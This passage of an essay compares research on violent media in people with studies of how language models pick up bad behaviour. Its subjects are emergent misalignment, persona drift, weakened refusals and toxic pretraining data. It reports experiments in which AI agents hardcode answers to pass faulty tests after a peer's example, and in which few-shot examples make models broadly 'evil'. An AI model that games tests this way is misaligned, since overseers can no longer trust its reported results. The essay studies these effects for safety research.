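A better test would separate what the peer did from what the team allows. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its design, where simulated agents rate what others do separately from what others think one ought to do. The test could vary Agent 4's message in the same way.

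| Agent 4's message | If agents copy the act | If agents infer permission |
|---|---|---|
| It hardcoded the answer, and the team lead rejected the work | More cheating | Less cheating |
| It left the test failing, although the team lead allows hardcoding | Less cheating | More cheating |
| It hardcoded the answer on another team with different rules | More cheating | Little change |

The first message resembles the film in Bandura's 1965 experiment that showed another adult punishing the attacker. Researchers should also send the messages before the agents start work, because Ozer and colleagues' messages reached many agents too late.

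This experiment could show whether a model uses information about permission, but not whether it cares about the team's approval. A model that has learned from stories how people react to a colleague's punishment might cheat less after reading about the rejection because it predicts that a person would do so.

### Examples in context and examples in training

The same examples can have different effects in context and in training. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using invented facts about celebrities, such as a statement that Daphne Barrington directed a particular film. The model almost never identified the right person from the description after fine-tuning on sentences that gave the name first, but it almost always did when the same sentences were in context.

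Fine-tuning works better for some other tasks. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models learned an artificial grammar better from fine-tuning than from examples in context, when the test used the same grammar. A model may therefore draw conclusions from a peer's message that it wouldn't draw after training on it, but learn a repeated pattern more thoroughly through training. A model can also take account of a warning in context but lose it in fine-tuning, as in the Negation Neglect experiments.

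Harmful examples can affect a model's wider behaviour whether the model is fine-tuned on them or reads them in context. *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (Afonin et al., 2026) reports that narrow examples in context can make a model broadly misaligned, as fine-tuning on insecure code can. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and gave the original either eight examples of evil answers in context or an instruction to be evil. Another language model rated the answers to 2,000 ordinary chatbot prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

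| Method | Average evil score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 |
| Eight evil answers in context | 17.5 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 |

Eight examples in context had a substantial effect without any training. After fine-tuning, the model gave its worst answers to prompts that the original model represented similarly to the insecure code. Li and colleagues found no such pattern with examples in context. They argue that fine-tuning doesn't simply give the model an evil persona.

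The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the examples in context were openly evil answers to general questions rather than insecure code, and the effects of the two would spread differently. A fairer test would use the same examples for both methods.

Context can also weaken the Assistant persona, which gives a deployed model some protection. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a test that asked Qwen 3 32B to play a role and then made a harmful request in the next message. Roles further from the Assistant made harmful answers possible, but distance alone did not determine the result. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

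### Persistence

A bad example can influence a model for the rest of a conversation. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) describes agents in a maze that copied earlier moves in their context, whether those moves were good or bad. The effect continued after the software dropped the first moves from the context, probably because the agents' later moves had followed the same pattern.

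Telling a model to disregard something it has read may not help much. In *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026), a user pressed a false claim on a model and then withdrew it. Answers recovered in only 2 of 14 combinations of model and test. Removing or rewriting the earlier conversation worked much more reliably.

Neither Ozer and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested whether the effects lasted after the conversation ended. If the software clears the context and the parameters stay the same, the next conversation starts with no trace of Agent 4. The children at Stanford, in contrast, remembered what they had seen after moving to another room. But many agents keep notes between tasks, and a note that the team hardcodes answers to faulty tests could affect the agent's next task. Developers may also train a later model on transcripts of agents at work, and the peer's example could then change that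 model's parameters.

Researchers could test whether the deviant message has a lasting effect by moving DeepSeek agents that have read it to a new team with a silent peer. Some agents would start with an empty context, some with their own notes and some with the full transcript. If agents with only their notes cheated more than those with an empty context, the effect of a single message would have outlasted the conversation without any further training.

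## Which findings about violent media should carry over

Psychologists have also struggled to establish whether bad examples have lasting effects. The children at Stanford copied the attack on the Bobo doll soon after watching it, but parents worry more about what years of violent films and games will do. Most of the recent research on this question is about video games.

### The size of the effect in people

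Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, pooled studies of six outcomes: aggressive behaviour, aggressive thoughts, aggressive feelings, physical arousal, loss of empathy, and helpfulness. They found statistically significant effects on all six and concluded that violent games are a cause of aggression. An effect is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, but in a large pool of data even a very small effect can be significant.

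Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018), in *Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression*, analyzed 24 studies that measured violent gaming first and physical aggression three months to four years later. The studies had more than 17,000 participants in total. After adjusting for participants' initial aggression, they estimated the link between gaming and later aggression at 0.113 by one method, on a scale similar to a correlation. The estimate fell to 0.078 when they controlled for other differences between participants.

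*Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a correlation of 0.059 between aggressive game play and later aggression. The correlation was 0.012, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in studies that scored higher for good practice, such as using a standard measure of aggression or publishing the analysis plan in advance. Studies whose introductions cited no conflicting research reported larger correlations (0.114) than studies that cited some (0.032), which suggests that researchers' expectations influenced the results.

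The newest large meta-analysis seems to point the other way. In *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development*, Teague, Somoray and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.16 between video gaming and aggression. But they counted gaming of every kind, so the figure doesn't isolate violent games. Only about a fifth of the results they collected accounted for how the children were at the start, and a statistical test suggested that journals had published too few studies with weak results.

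| Meta-analysis | Type of gaming | Link with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues | Violent | 0.113, or 0.078 with more controls |
| Drummond and colleagues | Violent | 0.059, or 0.012 in studies with more good practices |
| Teague and colleagues | Any | 0.16 |

Suppose half of a large group of teenagers play violent games. With a correlation of 0.06, 53% of the players and 47% of the others would be in the more aggressive half of the group. Scientific American notes that even an effect of 0.08 would explain less than one per cent of the variation in aggression.

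Mathur and VanderWeele (2019) compared several rival meta-analyses and argued that they conflict less than people think. Mathur defended this view in a comment on the annotation site Hypothesis, agreeing that the effects are almost always quite small but arguing that they add up when millions of people play. *Divergent meta-analyses do not present uniform evidence*, a reply to the two researchers, objects that they treat the meta-analyses as equally sound. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to disregard effects below 0.10, but one reviewer of their paper wanted a threshold of about 0.04 and another about 0.2. Their own result of 0.059 would count as meaningful under the first reviewer's threshold but not the second's.

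Newer studies still disagree. Kim (2024), in *The effect of media violence on aggression*, pooled 109 publications from 2015 to 2022 and found a link in all demographic groups. Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022), in *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect on Aggressive Affect*, found no link with aggressive feelings, and *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* found no link with aggressive behaviour. Critics also contest laboratory measures of aggression, because researchers can often score them in several ways and choose the result that suits their theory.

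Violent games probably have only a small lasting effect on aggression, and may have none. The American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression in 2015, but even it did not link them to violent crime, according to *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force*. Research on humans gives no good reason to expect violent text to have a large effect on language models, but it gives little reassurance either, because a model may respond to such text for different reasons than a person would.

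### Why it is hard to find the cause in people

People choose their games, and aggressive people may prefer violent ones. Suppose violent games have no effect on the 1,000 teenagers in a school. Of these, 200 are hot-tempered, and 70% of them play violent games, compared with 40% of the rest. Over a year, 30% of the hot-tempered teenagers and 5% of the others get into a fight, whatever they play.

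| | Hot-tempered | Others | Got into a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play violent games | 140 | 320 | 58 of 460 (12.6%) |
| Do not play them | 60 | 480 | 42 of 540 (7.8%) |

In this invented example, players fight more often, and playing and fighting correlate at 0.08, although the games caused none of the fighting. A moderate difference in taste is enough to produce a correlation as large as those in the dispute.

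Some evidence suggests that more aggressive adolescents choose violent games. Breuer, Vogelgesang and colleagues (2015) found evidence of this selection in *Violent Video Games and Physical Aggression*. Hedrih (2024), in *Study finds little evidence linking violent video games to increased aggression in adolescents*, describes a study of Czech adolescents in which the more physically aggressive ones tended to play slightly more violent games. The study's conclusion that the games had no significant effect on aggression is disputed. *Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* raises six concerns about the study, including that it drew causal conclusions from correlations.

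Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing teenagers who were equally aggressive at the start, as Prescott and colleagues tried to do. This would remove the difference in the invented school if a questionnaire measured temper perfectly, but real questionnaires don't, so some of the difference remains. Randomly assigning children to ten years of violent or peaceful television would solve the problem, but parents wouldn't agree to it.

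A developer chooses a language model's pretraining text, so they can train several models that differ only in that text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo 1B on the same filtered web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. A model's existing tendency toward abuse therefore couldn't have determined how much 4chan text it was trained on.

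Such experiments also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues trained each version only twice, so chance may explain some small differences. The models with more 4chan text also had more text in total, and a stricter comparison would have added the same amount of harmless forum text to the clean version. Self-selection can also return as a confound after deployment, because an agent that searches the web chooses some of what it reads.

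A causal effect in a model still doesn't show that there is one in people. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting abuse wherever it occurs in the text, so we would expect training on 4chan to make a base model more abusive. A teenager can watch a fight without wanting to join in, so that result would not be evidence of how violent media affects teenagers.

### Priming and arousal

Violent media might affect people briefly by bringing violent ideas to mind, an effect called priming. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* (2006) reports a meta-analysis in which short-term effects were larger in adults and long-term effects in children. It attributes the first result to adults having more beliefs and habits of thought for a violent film to activate. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, also suspect that priming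 accounts for most of the effects in short experiments.

Models have a close counterpart to priming, because text in the context changes the probability of everything that follows. In the forum example, one insult raised the probability of another from 2.5% to 32%. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) found in *RealToxicityPrompts* that further training could make a model less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, but that a suitable prompt could still elicit it. Violent text in the context should make violent continuations more likely, at least in a base model, and this is one of the safest predictions to carry over.

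The difference between adults and children may also have a counterpart in language models, since a model trained on more abuse has learned more that a hostile prompt can activate. Li and colleagues gave their models prompts meant to draw out toxic text and scored the toxicity of the replies from 0 to 100. The replies averaged 31 for the model trained on clean text and 46 for a model trained with 10% 4chan text. This fits the idea, but the second model may simply have been more abusive in general.

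Violent media can also excite people physically. A boy who has just watched a car chase may still have a racing heart and shove his brother over something unrelated. A language model has no heart rate, so we have no reason to expect this mechanism in one. A model may still behave similarly for another reason, as eight evil answers in context were enough to make models give more evil answers to ordinary questions.

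The two effects should also end differently. The boy will calm down in an hour or so, even if he keeps thinking about the film. A model's context doesn't fade with time, so if a user returns to a hostile conversation a week later, the model processes the same insults again. If the user instead starts a new conversation and the software carries nothing over, the effect ends immediately.

### Desensitisation

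People who see a lot of violence may come to find it less upsetting. Psychologists worry that this emotional desensitisation will make people less willing to help a real victim. Anderson and colleagues counted reduced empathy among the effects of violent games.

Desensitisation wears down an existing aversion to violence, and a base model has no such aversion when pretraining begins. Its loss on violent text does fall with exposure, but this is learning, and it makes the model better at telling violent text from harmless text. When Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal states, toxic statements were easier to identify in the model trained with 4chan text. This result gives no sign of desensitisation, but it can't rule out every kind, because a desensitised person might still recognise cruelty and merely care less about it.

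An assistant's refusals can weaken with further training, even on harmless text. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, ordinary training on mathematics problems weakened the models' refusals. The effect may look like emotional desensitisation, but this result suggests a different explanation, because children are not thought to become callous by doing mathematics. A developer who wants to protect an assistant's refusals should therefore worry about any further training, and desensitisation is a poor guide to which texts will weaken them. This is an inference from how models learn, since the experiments were not designed to test for desensitisation.

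### Learned scripts

Violent media affects people in the long term only if they learn something new from it. One thing they learn is what psychologists call a script, a remembered outline of how an event usually unfolds. A boy might learn from films that a man insulted in a bar must threaten the person who insulted him, and hit that person if the threat fails. Years later, he may follow the script without thinking. *Short-term and long-term effects of violent media on aggression* attributes the larger long-term effects in children to their learning new scripts more easily than adults do.

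Learning scripts is close to what pretraining rewards. To predict a novel well, a model has to learn what tends to follow an insult in a bar and how this differs from what follows one in a courtroom. The part of the human finding about learning scripts should therefore carry over very well.

The boy may adopt the film's script as his own way of handling insults. A model learns thousands of scripts for the same insult, including ones in which the man laughs or walks out, and the context determines which is likely. A script can still pass from a story to the Assistant. In the story experiments described earlier, GPT-4.1 learned from fictional advisers to give harmful advice after an insult but stayed helpful to polite users, so it had also learned when to give such advice.

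The idea that children are especially impressionable doesn't carry over so neatly, because models have no clear equivalent of childhood. Text that a model sees early in training may have less influence on its final behaviour than text it sees late. Tice and colleagues found that documents about misbehaving AI made a base model choose harmful options more often when the documents appeared only near the end of pretraining. But Korbak and colleagues got better results by labelling toxic text throughout pretraining than by doing so only later.

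Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in longer studies, whereas we might expect larger ones if scripts accumulated in people over years of gaming. This weakness in the theory about people is no reason to doubt that models learn scripts, because models learn them through repeated changes to their parameters.

### Cultivation

Cultivation theory holds that people who watch a lot of television come to see the real world as more like the world on television. Because murders are much more common in dramas than in most towns, heavy viewers overestimate how common violence is. This matters even if they don't become violent. A woman who thinks her quiet street is dangerous may stop her children from walking to school.

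This finding may carry over best, because a predictor learns frequencies from text, and text is far more likely to record a violent event than a calm one. Suppose a town has one stabbing in 1,000 evenings. The local paper always reports a stabbing but covers only one in a hundred quiet evenings, perhaps because of a choir concert. It will publish one article about the stabbing and roughly ten about quiet evenings.

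In general, if a share v of evenings are violent, and the paper reports violent evenings with probability a and quiet ones with probability b, the share of its reports that describe violence is

va / [va + (1 − v)b]

Here v is 0.001, a is 1 and b is 0.01, so the share is 9.1%. An ideal predictor trained on the newspaper would continue "Last night in the town" with a stabbing about one time in eleven, 91 times the true rate. Even if developers removed every fictional murder from the training text, the news would still overrepresent violence.

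People can use their own experience to correct the impression of violence they get from the news. Someone who lives on a quiet street may have walked down it hundreds of times without seeing a fight, although she may not give those walks enough weight. A language model has no such experience during pretraining, so it can learn about ordinary life only from people who thought it worth writing about.

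But the training text also contains crime statistics. If a user asks for the murder rate in Norway, the model may give the right number, because the question resembles the contexts in which encyclopedias and government tables report it. The distortion should be greater when a user asks for a story about a walk home in Oslo, or asks whether it is safe to let a ten-year-old walk to school. Post-training might correct some of these answers but not others.

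All of this is inference from the training objective, but an experiment could test it. Researchers could train several models on the same crime statistics and factual articles, then add crime fiction to some and an equal amount of domestic fiction to others. They would then ask each model for murder rates, continuations of ordinary scenes, and practical advice. If both groups gave the same murder rates but the models trained on crime fiction wrote more attacks and gave more fearful advice, this would be a kind of cultivation. If both groups gave similar answers to everything, the models would have learned to keep fiction separate from claims about the world, as they seem to do with Harry Potter.

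### Viewers who are already aggressive

As the 1972 report to the Surgeon General suggested, violent media may mainly affect children already predisposed to aggression. A child who often fights might notice more of the fighting on screen, find it more relevant to his life, and have more chances to try it. Anderson and colleagues found no sex differences in susceptibility, but sex is a poor measure of how aggressive someone already is.

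In a model, the nearest thing to a predisposition is the probability it already gives to hostile behaviour. Suppose a cue in the context is ten times as likely to come from an abusive author as from a civil one. By the calculation used for the forum, the cue raises the probability of an abusive author from 0.1% to 1%, from 5% to 34%, or from 50% to 91%. The cue therefore has a large effect on behaviour when the starting probability is intermediate and little effect when it is near 0% or 100%.

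The cheating experiment partly followed this pattern. Models that always or never cheated with a silent teammate hardly changed after the bad example, though the GPT-5.6 Sol agents never read it. DeepSeek, which cheated some of the time, changed the most. Kimi also cheated some of the time but did not cheat more after the bad example, so an intermediate starting point doesn't guarantee an effect.

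We should expect abusive text in context to have more effect on a model that is already predisposed to abuse. In training, however, each abusive text should change such a model less, because the model already assigns such text a higher probability.

Fine-tuning on whole conversations can make it harder to tell which findings carry over, because it may change which character the Assistant seems to be. In one OpenAI study, for example, fine-tuning on human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that became slightly incoherent or were already slightly misaligned. This resembles the claim that violent media affects predisposed people more, but the result is a small part of that study.

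### The benefits of kind examples

Kind examples may affect people too. *Video games do affect social outcomes* pooled 98 studies with 36,965 participants. Violent games were linked to more aggression and less helping, and prosocial games, in which players help other characters, had the opposite effects. *The Playing Brain*, a review of research on children, describes experiments in which playing a prosocial game even briefly made people more helpful. Such games also made players less likely to see an accident, such as a spilled drink, as a deliberate provocation.

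The review's explanation for these results is the General Learning Model, a theory that people learn from both hostile and kind content in games. The same principle applies to next-token prediction, which raises the probability of a patient reply as readily as that of an insult. Developers have an advantage over parents because they can write as many examples as they like and train the model on all of them.

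The findings on models are more encouraging than those on games. Documents about well-behaved AI systems greatly reduced harmful choices in Tice and colleagues' models, and example refusals helped in Maini and colleagues' experiment. But novels with a kind AI companion worked much less well than documents about the relevant dilemmas. A developer should therefore expect little from pleasant stories in general and more from text that shows an assistant handling the situations it will meet. The models were small, though, and had much lighter post-training than a commercial assistant.

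### How much toxic text is too much

Early research on toxic text in pretraining found that it had both benefits and drawbacks for models, whereas critics' fears about violent media imply that more exposure should do people more harm. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that developers might have to choose between a model that identifies toxic text well and one that generates less of it. Li and colleagues recount that filtering out toxic text also made models worse at answering questions on most subjects. Later fine-tuning reduced the effects of these choices but did not remove them.

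Li and colleagues asked whether the trade-off would change after developers tried to make the model less toxic. They trained six versions of OLMo 1B on 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens each, with 4chan text making up 0% to 25% of the data in steps of five percentage points. They chose 25% as the maximum to be sure of exceeding any useful amount, and they advise developers not to use that much.

The researchers then looked for toxicity inside the models trained with 0% and 25% 4chan text. They ran 8,960 human-labelled statements through both models and trained a linear probe on each attention head, one of the small components that pass information between tokens. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 4chan text. But that model also had more heads whose probes were unusually accurate, and developers can use those heads to control toxicity.

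Li and colleagues steered the model, meaning they changed its internal state while it wrote. In each of the 30 heads, they found the direction that separated toxic from harmless text and pushed the state away from toxicity with weak, medium or strong force. The first two columns below give the average toxicity of the output, from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. One set concerned 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people, and the other consisted of unfinished sentences likely to draw out abuse. The last column gives the model's loss on ordinary web text, where a lower loss means better prediction.

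| Training text and steering | Prompts about groups | Unfinished sentences | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
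| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, training on 4chan text made the model more toxic, as a simple exposure theory would predict. But when both models were steered the same way, the one trained on 4chan text became less toxic than the one trained only on clean data. The benefit was greatest when 4chan text made up ten per cent of the training data, and it shrank above that.

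However, strong steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, so its perplexity nearly doubled, from about 14 to 25. A fairer comparison is between models with similar losses, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model was much less toxic on the prompts about groups (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on the unfinished sentences (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage is therefore real for some prompts but smaller than it appears in the bottom row.

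The result doesn't depend entirely on steering. Li and colleagues also used direct preference optimisation, a common post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the results from that method.

| Share of 4chan text | Prompts about groups | Unfinished sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 26.9 | 13.2 |
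| 20% | 29.3 | 16.0 |

Here the loss on web text barely changed, so the improvement didn't make ordinary prediction much worse. This result is stronger evidence for developers than the steering results, because the method resembles what they already do to assistants. Training on example answers alone helped much less. After that training, toxicity on the prompts about groups was 39.3 with clean text and 37.6 with 10% 4chan text.

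Li and colleagues also attacked the steered models with prompts optimised to break their defences. The attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. The difference is only 15 requests, which could be due to chance.

### Why exposure can make a behaviour easier to remove

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that a model has to store many features in a limited number of dimensions. Represent each feature by an arrow of length one. If t is the arrow for toxicity and f is the arrow for something harmless, such as informal speech, then pushing the internal state a distance s away from toxicity also changes the harmless feature by

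−s(t · f)

If the two arrows are at right angles, t · f is zero and the model can lose its toxicity without losing its informality. If t · f is 0.9, a push of 10 units against toxicity also removes 9 units of informality. Li and colleagues define a feature's entanglement as the largest such overlap, regardless of sign.

The researchers tested this in a tiny network with four dimensions and twelve features. Each feature was a short repeating sequence, and one group of sequences was rarer than the others. At most four features could be at right angles to one another, because the network had only four dimensions. As the researchers added more examples of the rare group, its entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features. This makes sense because confusing a rare feature with a common one adds little to the loss when the rare one hardly ever appears.

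By analogy, a model that has seen little abuse may represent it in a way that overlaps with slang, anger or talk about minorities, so suppressing the abuse also damages some of the model's ability to handle these. A model that has seen more abuse can separate it more cleanly, which lets developers remove it with less damage. The probes in the larger models support this account indirectly, though they measured how easily toxicity could be identified, which is not quite the same as how much it overlaps with other concepts.

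Research on observational learning gives no reason to expect this. It would suggest that a boy who spends every evening on 4chan will pick up more of its habits, and that his parents will find them harder to break. Li and colleagues offer a different human comparison, pointing out that people are often offensive because they don't know the many ways a remark can offend. Someone who knows more slurs can avoid more of them if he wants to. In a language model, developers supply the equivalent of that wish through steering and post-training.

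The result may not apply to dangerous knowledge, such as a weapon recipe, where deleting the text from the training data has a clearer advantage. For abusive text, SLUNG may let a model gain some of the benefit of reading it without being trained to write it. A developer who releases a base model gets the extra toxicity without the post-training that makes up for it.

### The findings compared

The last column of this table rates the evidence about models, not the evidence about people.

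| Finding about people | Human mechanism | Counterpart in a model | What to expect | Evidence in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent media prime aggression | Violent scenes activate ideas the viewer already has | Hostile text in context makes more of it likely | Carries over while the text is in context | Strong |
| Violent media cause arousal | Heart rate and anger rise for a while | No bodily counterpart | Does not carry over, though context can have similar effects | Inference |
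| Viewers become desensitised | Repeated violence becomes less upsetting | No initial distress to wear down in pretraining | Does not carry over; recognition may improve | Inference, with indirect support |
| Viewers learn violent scripts | They remember how violent encounters unfold | Pretraining rewards learning such sequences | Learning carries over; use depends on context and character | Strong for learning, moderate for use |
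| Heavy viewers overestimate violence | They take television as a guide to the world | A predictor learns how often text describes violence | Carries over, most of all in stories and open-ended advice | Inference |
| Aggressive viewers are affected more | Violent scenes fit their existing habits | Hostile behaviour already has some probability | Holds better in context than in training | Weak and mixed |
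| Prosocial media make people kinder | They learn from helpful examples | Training makes helpful replies more likely | Carries over when the examples fit the assistant's situation | Moderate, from small models |
| Punished violence attracts less imitation | Viewers expect the same consequences | Punishment is more text to predict | Should not be relied on | Moderate, mostly from fine-tuning |
| People copy those they identify with | They feel similar or want to be | Labels and resemblance connect characters to the Assistant | Carries over in part, without the feeling | Moderate |
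| More exposure does more harm | Scripts and habits build up | Abuse becomes more likely but easier to isolate | Holds for base models; can reverse after post-training | Moderate, from small models |
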